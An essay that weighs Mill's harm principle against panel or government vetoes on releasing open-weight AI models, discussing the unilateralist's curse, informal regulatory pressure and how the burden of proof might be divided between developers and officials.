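Mill feared the tyranny of the majority as much as that of kings. He thought that if all mankind except one person held an opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. Letting a majority, or a panel acting for it, block one developer's release may look like the tyranny he feared.

People may vote against a model for reasons unrelated to harm, such as disliking its answers about religion or finding AI unsettling. Panel members may also have interests of their own. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release theirs. A panel of established developers would therefore be a bad judge of a newcomer's model.

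But Mill also recognised "the right inherent in society, to ward off crimes against itself by antecedent precautions", and he never thought that actions should be as free as opinions. The developer posted the weights without asking people who live near a hospital whether they accepted the risk that someone would shut it down. Özcan and colleagues complain that the decision rests on the developer's judgement alone, and call each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". On this view, the developer is the one exercising power over others, and a veto only lets those people defend themselves.

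The public's lack of consent is a good reason to give it a part in deciding how much risk developers may impose on everyone, but not a reason to give each person a veto. If everyone exposed to a risk could forbid it, nobody could drive a car or open a chemical works. A vote doesn't supply the missing consent either, because the people who are outvoted have still not agreed, and people in other countries face the same risk without having a vote.

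There is also a practical argument for a shared decision. If ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. But a panel on which any member can block a release has the opposite problem. With ten members, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, it would block about 65 per cent of safe models. A majority vote avoids both problems fairly well if the members judge independently, but they may not if they all read the same test report.

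A panel's veto over release is self-protection if the panel has to identify a definite risk to other people, but it becomes tyranny if disapproval is enough. One test is whether the panel would also block an equally dangerous model whose answers its members liked. Disapproval would be harder to disguise as a concern about danger if the panel had to publish its reasons, exclude the developer's competitors and allow an appeal.

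### Pressure without a law

A government can also stop a release without passing a law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, at the government's request, launched its closed model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch in July. Yet by its own terms, the executive order on testing does not authorise any licensing requirement.

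A request is voluntary only if the company can safely refuse, and a company that has just seen a rival come under export controls may well doubt that it can. Mill's principle applies to the pressure of opinion as well as to legal penalties, so an official who gets his way by hinting at trouble has to meet the same test as one who issues an order. Informal pressure is worse in one way, because outsiders cannot tell what standard the officials are using. In August, Democratic senators had to write to the White House asking for its policy on "limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

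Private pressure can count as coercion too. If all the large hosting companies agreed to shut out a developer to punish it for an earlier release, they would have to show that the release had been reckless.

### Who has to prove what?

Mill wrote that "all restraint, *quâ* restraint, is an evil", meaning that a restriction is bad in itself, even when its benefits justify it. So whoever wants the restriction has to make the case for it. The signatories of the July letter go further and ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for frequent harms such as fraud, but not for epidemics, because the first demonstrated harm might be a million deaths.

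Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do harm, so a strict official could use this standard to refuse every application.

It would be better to divide the burden of proof between the government and the developer. The government should first have to show that models of a certain kind could plausibly do grave harm, so that a model that only sorts photographs would never need official review. For models that meet that threshold, the developer should have to run the tests and hand over the results, because it has the model and knows most about it. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, meant roughly this when she said that companies should be able to show "they've done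 their homework". If officials still want to stop the release, they should have to show that it would add to the danger from models already available, and that no lighter restriction would be enough.

When the tests leave the question open, the developer should be free to release the model if the worst likely result is more fraud. If the worst likely result is an epidemic, officials should be able to delay the release for a fixed period while they look for better evidence.
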